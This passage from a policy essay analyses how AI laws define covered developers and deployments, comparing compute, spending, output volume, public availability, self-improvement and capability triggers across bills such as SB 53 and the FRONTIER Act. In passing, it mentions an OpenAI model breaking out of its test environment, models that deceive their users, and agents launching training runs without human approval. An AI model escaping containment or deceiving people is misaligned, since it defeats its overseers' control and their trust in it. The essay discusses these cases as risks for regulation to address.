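| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing outside assessment |

Every developer in the table must also have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

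A smaller gap remains because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $8 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the bottom tier and would not need a safety framework. Legislators could fix this by dropping the revenue test. That would hardly affect small businesses, since few spend $1 billion on AI.

The definition of spending is better drafted because it counts money when a company pays or owes it, however the company records it in its accounts. Without that rule, a developer could spend $1.2 billion on a training project, spread the cost over five years in its accounts and show only $720 million in the first three. But the definition covers training, security and evaluation without mentioning the cost of serving customers, so developers would still have a reason to attribute the cost of shared chips to serving customers.

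Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended tiers as fair, arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Tiers also reduce the incentive to stay small, because each threshold costs less to cross. If the $10 million of duties in the opening example came in five widely spaced steps of $2 million, a developer would give up at most $10 million of revenue to avoid a step, instead of $50 million.

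French data offer some support for this. Garicano and colleagues also studied a threshold at ten employees, where the added duties are lighter, and found that it imposed almost no continuing cost on labour. But each tier adds another figure for companies and regulators to calculate and dispute. The last step in the FRONTIER Act is also still steep, because a company that spent $9.9 billion over three years would avoid the continuing assessment.

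### Presumptions, designation and anti-avoidance clauses

A rebuttable presumption treats a company as covered unless it proves otherwise. The EU's compute threshold works this way, since a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence. However, regulators need time to read the arguments, and the process favours companies with large legal departments.

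Presumptions could be especially useful for recursive self-improvement, where the cause of faster progress is hard to establish. A law could presume that AI assistance was responsible whenever a developer's rate of progress doubled. A developer that had sped up because of a better training technique could then open its records to show this.

Designation lets a regulator cover a company or model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A developer that stopped training at 9.9×10^24 operations therefore could not count on being exempt. But designation is slow when a regulator has to gather evidence and defend its decision in court, as the Commission has had to do against Zalando.

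An anti-avoidance clause requires courts to disregard arrangements meant to escape a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its thresholds. A broad clause like this can cover tricks nobody foresaw, but the regulator has to prove that the company meant to avoid the rule, and companies often have a plausible commercial reason for what they did.

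Clauses aimed at one method of avoidance are more predictable. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act count the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that used 8×10^25 operations at first and 3×10^25 afterwards has passed 10^26 and cannot claim to have trained two smaller models. Neither kind of clause would catch a developer that actually trained a smaller model to stay below the threshold. That developer has disguised nothing, and if the smaller model is just as dangerous, the threshold was poorly chosen.

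### Checking the reported figures

None of these tools works if a company can report a false figure without much risk. Askenazy and colleagues recommend that the French government check firms' sizes against payroll data, which it already has. For AI, a regulator could compare a developer's reported compute with its chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use. A developer would find it hard to keep half of its computing out of all these records, although they would not show exactly how many operations went into one model.

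ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law includes no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025). If the state had a one in ten chance of detecting a violation, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, probably less than the cost of complying.

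The July FRONTIER Act requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, but the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, not its size. A company that wrongly reported $900 million in spending would not count as large, so it would not have to hire the auditor who might notice the error. Audits of size therefore need to cover companies below the threshold too. Auditing every frontier developer that spends more than half the threshold amount would add few companies and remove much of the temptation to underreport.

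### California's criteria for reviewing its definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will affect for years how California manages AI risk.

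The department has to consider public comments and comparable federal and international thresholds. It also has to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment if a definition covers it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Legislators wrote these criteria for tests of compute and revenue, but the criteria are also useful for comparing tests of deployment.

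| Deployment test | Can a developer know in advance? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output volume, counted in users | Roughly, from forecasts | Only if the law defines a user precisely | Roughly, from panels and surveys |
| Public availability of a service | Yes | Usually, but vetted access causes disputes | Yes, by trying to get access |
| Public availability of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, by downloading them |
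| Self-improvement, by share of computing | Yes, from its own plans | No, because research overlaps with other work | Only with the company's records |
| Self-improvement, by speed of progress | No | No | Only with the company's records |

Public availability does best because the developer decides whether to release the system and everyone can see the result. User counts fall in the middle because a developer cannot be sure how popular a product will be, though a rolling average gives it several months' warning. Self-improvement does worst, especially if the legal test is its effect on the speed of research.

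Self-improvement's low scores are a reason to improve verification, for example by giving state evaluators access to computing records, as AB 1's evaluator scheme might allow. They do not mean California should ignore self-improvement, because these criteria measure how easy a rule is to apply, and an easily applied rule can still miss the danger. The statute also requires the department to ensure that the definitions cover models and developers at the frontier, and the developer furthest ahead may use its best AI only internally.

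Compute meets the first two criteria well, but it meets the third less well than many drafters assumed. Outside estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high, so a compute test also requires the company's records.

### Who should update a threshold

California leaves updates to its legislature, which gives a new threshold democratic legitimacy but takes time. If legislators acted on the January 2027 report during that year's session, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan proposed a lower compute threshold in AB 1 without waiting for the report.

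An agency can act faster if Congress gives it the power. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security review the bill's thresholds at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. But the Under Secretary could only increase them. That is the wrong direction for the compute threshold, because training is quickly becoming more efficient. An official who found that dangerous models now took only 10^25 operations to train would have to ask Congress for a new law. Allowing only increases makes more sense for the revenue and spending thresholds, which inflation erodes.

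The usual American rulemaking procedure is slow, but agencies and Congress can shorten it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that agencies can skip public comment or the waiting period before a rule takes effect if they have "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait in October 2023, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Major rules also go through a White House review that typically adds several months. Congress can exempt a rule from that review, set a deadline or shorten the comment period.

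Courts may still reject the new definition. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because the statute was ambiguous and courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation. *Loper Bright* has since ended that deference, so the association would have a better chance today. A court could likewise reject an agency's definition of "significant deployments" if Congress regulated them without stating who may define the term.

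Explicit authority solves most of this problem, but it may be worded too narrowly. A statute that lets an agency change the number of operations may not let it switch to the number of users or the amount of research computing when compute stops being a good guide. A drafter who expects the measure to become obsolete should authorise the agency to replace it.

Very broad authority is more open to legal challenge. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand its lawmaking power to an agency without giving it an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test has been easy to satisfy, and when the Institute for Law and AI's paper appeared, the Supreme Court had struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But some justices want a stricter test. The related major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic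 or political importance. A statute would be safer if it listed the harms it was meant to prevent and the measures an agency could choose from.

A legislature could also write the update into the law, for instance by dividing the compute threshold by a fixed number each year. Companies could then plan years ahead, and no agency would have to act. But the number may be wrong. After three years, dividing by six each year would give a threshold one-eighth as high as dividing by three would, so the law would still need a way to correct the number.

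### Certainty for companies, discretion for regulators

With a fixed threshold, a developer can know its obligations before it commits money to a training run or a launch. This matters most to smaller companies, which cannot easily absorb an unexpected duty or pay for a long dispute. But a fixed threshold also lets every company see exactly how far it can go without triggering those obligations.

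Discretion removes that safe stopping point, but it has drawbacks even when a regulator uses it well. A developer that might be designated at any time may delay a harmless product or overspend on compliance. Agencies may also avoid using their discretion if they expect to lose in court.

Discretion is more practical in AI than in most fields because there are so few frontier developers. France needed a numerical rule because no ministry could examine every firm and decide which ones should have a works council. A regulator could examine ten AI developers individually. It could use fixed thresholds to cover the obvious cases and designate the occasional company that fell below them but posed a similar risk. A designated developer should get written reasons, time to respond and a right of appeal, because a government could otherwise use this power to punish a company it disliked.

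## Combining the three criteria, and the alternatives to them

A legislature that sets thresholds for output volume, public availability and recursive self-improvement must also decide how many of them a deployment has to meet before extra duties apply. Six invented examples show how much that decision affects which deployments face those duties.

Suppose the volume limit is one trillion output tokens a month and covers internal use as well as public services. A model counts as public if anyone can sign up for it or download it. The self-improvement criterion applies when a developer's own agents plan and run AI experiments.

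| Deployment | Output tokens a month | Above the limit? | Public? | Used for AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with 100 million users | 1.5 trillion | Yes | Yes | No |
| University's small open-weight model | 30 million | No | Yes | No |
| Leading open-weight release | Unknown | Nobody can tell | Yes | Not by its developer |
| Hacking-capable model for 200 selected organisations | 200 billion | No | No | No |
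| 5,000 internal agents doing AI research | 648 billion | No | No | Yes |
| 10,000 internal agents doing mathematics | 158 billion | No | No | No |

The chatbot figure assumes that each user gets 30 answers a month of 500 tokens each. The university's model has 2,000 users with the same usage. Each organisation with the hacking-capable model produces a billion tokens. The research agents write 50 tokens a second all month, and the mathematics agents work at the same speed for 88 hours, like those that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody can count the output of the leading open-weight model, because it runs on other people's computers.

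### Any one, any two or all three

Scoring the rules requires judging which deployments deserve extra duties. The university's deployment does not, because its model is far weaker than models people can already download. The mathematics agents are a debatable case. A proof harms nobody, but thousands of agents running an unreleased model could break out of their test environment, as an OpenAI model did in the summer of 2026. The scores below therefore assume that a rule should cover every deployment except the university's.

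| Rule | Correctly covered | Missed | Unnecessarily covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one criterion is enough | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two criteria are necessary | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All three are necessary | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The "any one" rule does best, but its mistakes are serious. It covers the university's model but not the hacking-capable one, which may be the most dangerous of the six. The developer restricted access to that model because of the danger, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and the restriction also keeps it outside the rule. The rule also does not cover the mathematics agents, because they have no public users, write too little and are not working on AI.

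A rule that requires meeting any one of the criteria is also at least as broad as its broadest criterion. If the self-improvement criterion covered every use of AI to write research code, a two-person startup that wrote such code with a coding assistant would qualify.

Requiring two criteria excludes the university's model but leaves only the chatbot, and whether the chatbot is covered depends on how much people use it. If each user got 19 answers a month instead of 30, its output would be 950 billion tokens and the rule would cover nothing. The research agents' status also depends on a small difference in volume. They would pass the limit if there were about 7,700 of them, so a company with 7,800 agents would have extra duties that a company with 7,600 would avoid. The leading open-weight release might well meet two criteria, but no regulator could prove it.

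No deployment in the table meets all three criteria. A model could meet them if the law assessed models instead of deployments, because a large company might use one model for both its chatbot and its research agents. That model would be public, heavily used and involved in AI research. But the company could avoid the rule by giving its researchers a slightly different version.

### Adding a minimum capability level

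A minimum capability requirement would exempt the university. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The university's model would fall well outside that definition, but the leading open-weight release would probably meet it, since open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on average.

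The floor cannot add the two deployments that the "any one" rule misses, because an additional condition can only remove deployments from a rule. It might also remove a deployment that the rule should cover. A free chatbot may run on a cheap model that is more than a year behind the best, and such a model can still give a teenager dangerous advice about self-harm. The floor therefore makes more sense for released weights than for a volume test aimed at everyday harms.

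A floor that moves with the frontier can also exclude models that are still dangerous. A model that could break into hospital networks in 2026 might fall below the floor in 2027, even though it is just as capable and hospitals may not have fixed the flaws it exploits. The number of models above the floor also depends on the pace of progress. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope, because the best systems of a year ago would be nearly as good as today's.

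Capability has to be an alternative trigger if a law is to cover the hacking-capable model. The law could apply to any deployment that meets one criterion and the floor, or to any model with a specific dangerous ability, however few people use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar structure, with one sufficient threshold for general capability and others for particular kinds of risk. A law with both triggers covers at least four of the five deployments and leaves out the university. It covers the mathematics agents only if their model also has a dangerous ability, which is likely but not certain for a general-purpose system that strong.

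By this point, much of the definition depends on the capability test, so a law may not need deployment criteria at all.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

One alternative is to regulate the company instead of classifying its deployments. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. A covered company would have duties for all its risky activities, including how it trains, tests and guards its models.

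Their best argument against deployment thresholds is that some risks do not come from deployment. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build its own powerful model, or a poorly vetted employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. Other risks come from combining systems. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each could look acceptable when assessed separately, but the two together could be dangerous.

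Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to exploit them. Frontier companies also change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would have to update a trigger based on companies less often than one based on models.

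If one large developer ran the chatbot, the hacking-capable model and both groups of internal agents, this approach would cover all four without any argument about tokens or public access. It would also exempt the university. It might not cover the leading open-weight release, because a developer that spent $400 million a year would be far below the $1 billion annual trigger. Ball's draft statute applies the same threshold to spending over three years, so it would cover that developer, whose three-year total would be $1.2 billion. Neither would cover a developer that reached the frontier for $200 million a year.

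*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warns against general tests of company size. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. Such tests can also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A test of AI spending would largely avoid covering those companies, but it could still miss small organisations that build risky models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for regulating those.

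A spending test also misses companies that deploy AI without developing much of it. A firm could build a chatbot for 100 million people on someone else's open-weight model and spend only $30 million a year on research. Its users would face the same risks as a large developer's customers, and a volume threshold would cover the firm.

Regulating the company also does not remove the need to decide which deployments matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers report at regular intervals and, between reports, disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a substantial risk of severe harm. That avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. But someone still has to decide whether giving 200 organisations a hacking tool is a major decision. The duty therefore still requires a test of significance, although fewer companies have to apply it.

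### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The simplest argument for capability tests is that they measure something much closer to the danger. A system that can hack is dangerous whether it has fifty users or fifty million.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) agrees that capability would be a more direct trigger but points out that developers often discover what a system can do only after training or even deploying it. By then, someone may have stolen the model or used it to do serious harm.

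A capability trigger can also discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. If duties apply only to models with a proven ability to help make biological weapons, a company can avoid those duties by not testing for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public relies so heavily on developers' research into their own models. A law can reduce the problem by requiring the test and making only the later duties depend on the result. It then needs another criterion to determine who must run the test, which could be deployment.

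A further complication is that reasoning models usually perform better when they have longer to think, which uses more computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2024 claim by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that giving models longer to think was like a 100,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency. A model might therefore fail a hacking test when it has ten minutes for each task but pass when it has ten days. A single result at ordinary settings is weak evidence of what 10,000 agents could achieve in 88 hours.

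*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems after training, finds that the training compute thresholds in existing laws are "silent on inference", the running of a trained model. It recommends using them only as a first screen. It also cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or running a smaller model with unusually large amounts of compute.

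Output volume could be more useful for setting the conditions of a capability test than for measuring harm. If a developer plans to let a model generate a billion tokens on one problem, a test that allows it 100,000 is unrealistic. The relevant figure is output per task, because a monthly total would make a chatbot that answers billions of easy questions look more demanding than a research project that devotes all its output to one hard question.

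### Regulating particular uses

A volume threshold counts an answer about dinner the same as a decision about a mortgage if both contain the same number of tokens. A use-based law would regulate only the mortgage decision. This is a strong argument for regulating by use where lawmakers already understand the harm, as with unfair lending or hiring. A small tool that screens job applicants for 50 employers could do more damage to people's careers than a general chatbot with a million users.

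Use-based laws can cover a surprisingly wide range of uses, however. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and many business users. It would have covered AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was broad enough to include the smaller decisions leading up to the final one. An employer might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw its job advertisement on social media, or the chatbot it used to draft the job description.

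That objection is to one bill's wording, and a shorter list of uses would address much of it. Their point about dangers that begin in training is harder to answer. If a model has learned to deceive people, a dentist who uses it to manage appointments can hardly be responsible for finding out, since the model might deceive the dentist too.

The self-improvement criterion is also a use-based rule, but it avoids most of these problems. It covers only one use, few companies use models that way on a large scale, and those that do normally built the model themselves, so they have the knowledge and records to comply. Covering every other worrying use this way would be much harder, because legislators would have to foresee those uses. A list written in 2025 might not have included thousands of agents working on a single mathematics problem.

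### Approval before release

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system for advanced models, in which independent organisations would evaluate the models. The case for requiring approval is strongest where mistakes are permanent, because an approval rule lets the government stop a dangerous model before the public can download it, while a volume threshold applies only after a system is in heavy use.

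A legislature that requires approval for AI models still has to define which models need it. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required government testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill used a compute threshold to determine which developers it covered. It would therefore have had all the weaknesses of that measure.

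A rule about release also misses the research and mathematics agents, unless the company plans to release their model. The SAFE AI Act would cover both groups because it would require tests before internal deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028.

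The most serious objection concerns political power. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that by the summer of 2026 the United States already had a system of pre-release approval, without a statute. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing, but by the end of the month the government had restricted Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios reported on 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

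The delay to GPT-5.6 was short, but secret rules could allow much worse. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or blocks a company while approving its rival. A numerical threshold leaves less room for favouritism, because the same figure applies to every company and a court can check it.

This is an argument for limiting the power to block models, and the Center for American Progress itself accepts that a president may need a temporary power to do so. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn a decision. A licensing statute with those protections would be better than informal requests that companies are afraid to refuse. It is less clear whether Congress would pass one. CSIS, whose comparison runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding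 state proposals had failed while more modest ones became law.

### Different duties for different criteria

The "any one" rule is hard on the university partly because meeting a single criterion triggers every duty. Suppose testing costs $2 million a year, and incident reporting and research disclosures cost $500,000 each. A university that published a small model would have to pay $3 million a year, even though it has few users and no research agents. If each criterion triggered only the duties that fit it, the university would pay only for testing. With a capability floor, a cheap screening test would probably be enough.

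*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of the duty. It also addresses when a company can know it has crossed the threshold. A developer that learns only after deployment that it is covered cannot go back and change how it managed its training data. User and token counts become available late, so they suit duties that a company can begin late. A decision to publish weights comes before publication, so it can trigger a test. One possible arrangement follows.

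| Trigger | Main duty | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| High output volume | Monitor live output and report incidents | When average output passes the limit |
| Public service | Publish the model's risks and safeguards | At launch |
| Public weights, above a capability floor | Test for dangerous abilities | Before publication |
| Use in AI research | Disclose the use to the regulator | Before the use begins, then regularly |
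| Specific dangerous ability | Vet users and secure the model | When a test finds the ability |

A volume trigger is crude, so it suits a light duty such as incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that reporting burdens a company only when something goes wrong. A recipe assistant with fifty million users might have almost nothing to report, so covering it unnecessarily would do little harm. A licensing requirement based on the same user count would be much harder to justify.

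A very large service could still overwhelm a regulator. If it caused serious harm 100 times a day, it would have 36,500 cases a year. The regulator would learn more from monthly totals for common harms and separate reports for the worst cases. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would have 15 days to report what the draft calls a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

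Companies may not report everything they should. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points to evidence that compliance is low even when reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is compulsory. It favours compulsory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, beginning with a narrow list of harms and expanding it as evidence accumulates. User reports cannot provide the same check on internal agents, because only the company's staff can witness problems, whereas a chatbot might have 100 million users who could report them.

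For AI research, disclosure is the easiest duty to defend at present. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models. A lighter duty can generally have a broader trigger. Almost every developer would meet a broad test of such use, which would be a serious flaw if the test triggered a cap on computing but matters much less if it triggers a short report. If a company reported that its agents now launch training runs without human approval, the regulator could investigate or the legislature could impose stricter limits.

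Matched duties would also suit the hacking-capable model better. Its developer would have to show how it chose the 200 organisations and what stops outsiders from using their accounts, but would not have to publish a guide for the general public or count tokens. The same security duties would apply to the mathematics agents if tests found a dangerous ability in their model. If tests found none, no extra duties would apply, so rules on containment would still have to cover ordinary experiments.

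The main drawback of this arrangement is complexity. It needs five definitions where a test of the developer might need one, and each gives a company another chance to decide that it is exempt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns about an earlier New York law on AI under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and many did nothing.

A developer test could help solve this problem if the law required every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research to file a statement about each trigger, including those it believes it has not met. The statement would list its largest services, planned weight releases, restricted models and research agents. A company that wanted to avoid a duty would have to make a false statement to the regulator, which is riskier than staying silent. Smaller companies would file only when they met a trigger, so the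 system would still depend on their honesty.
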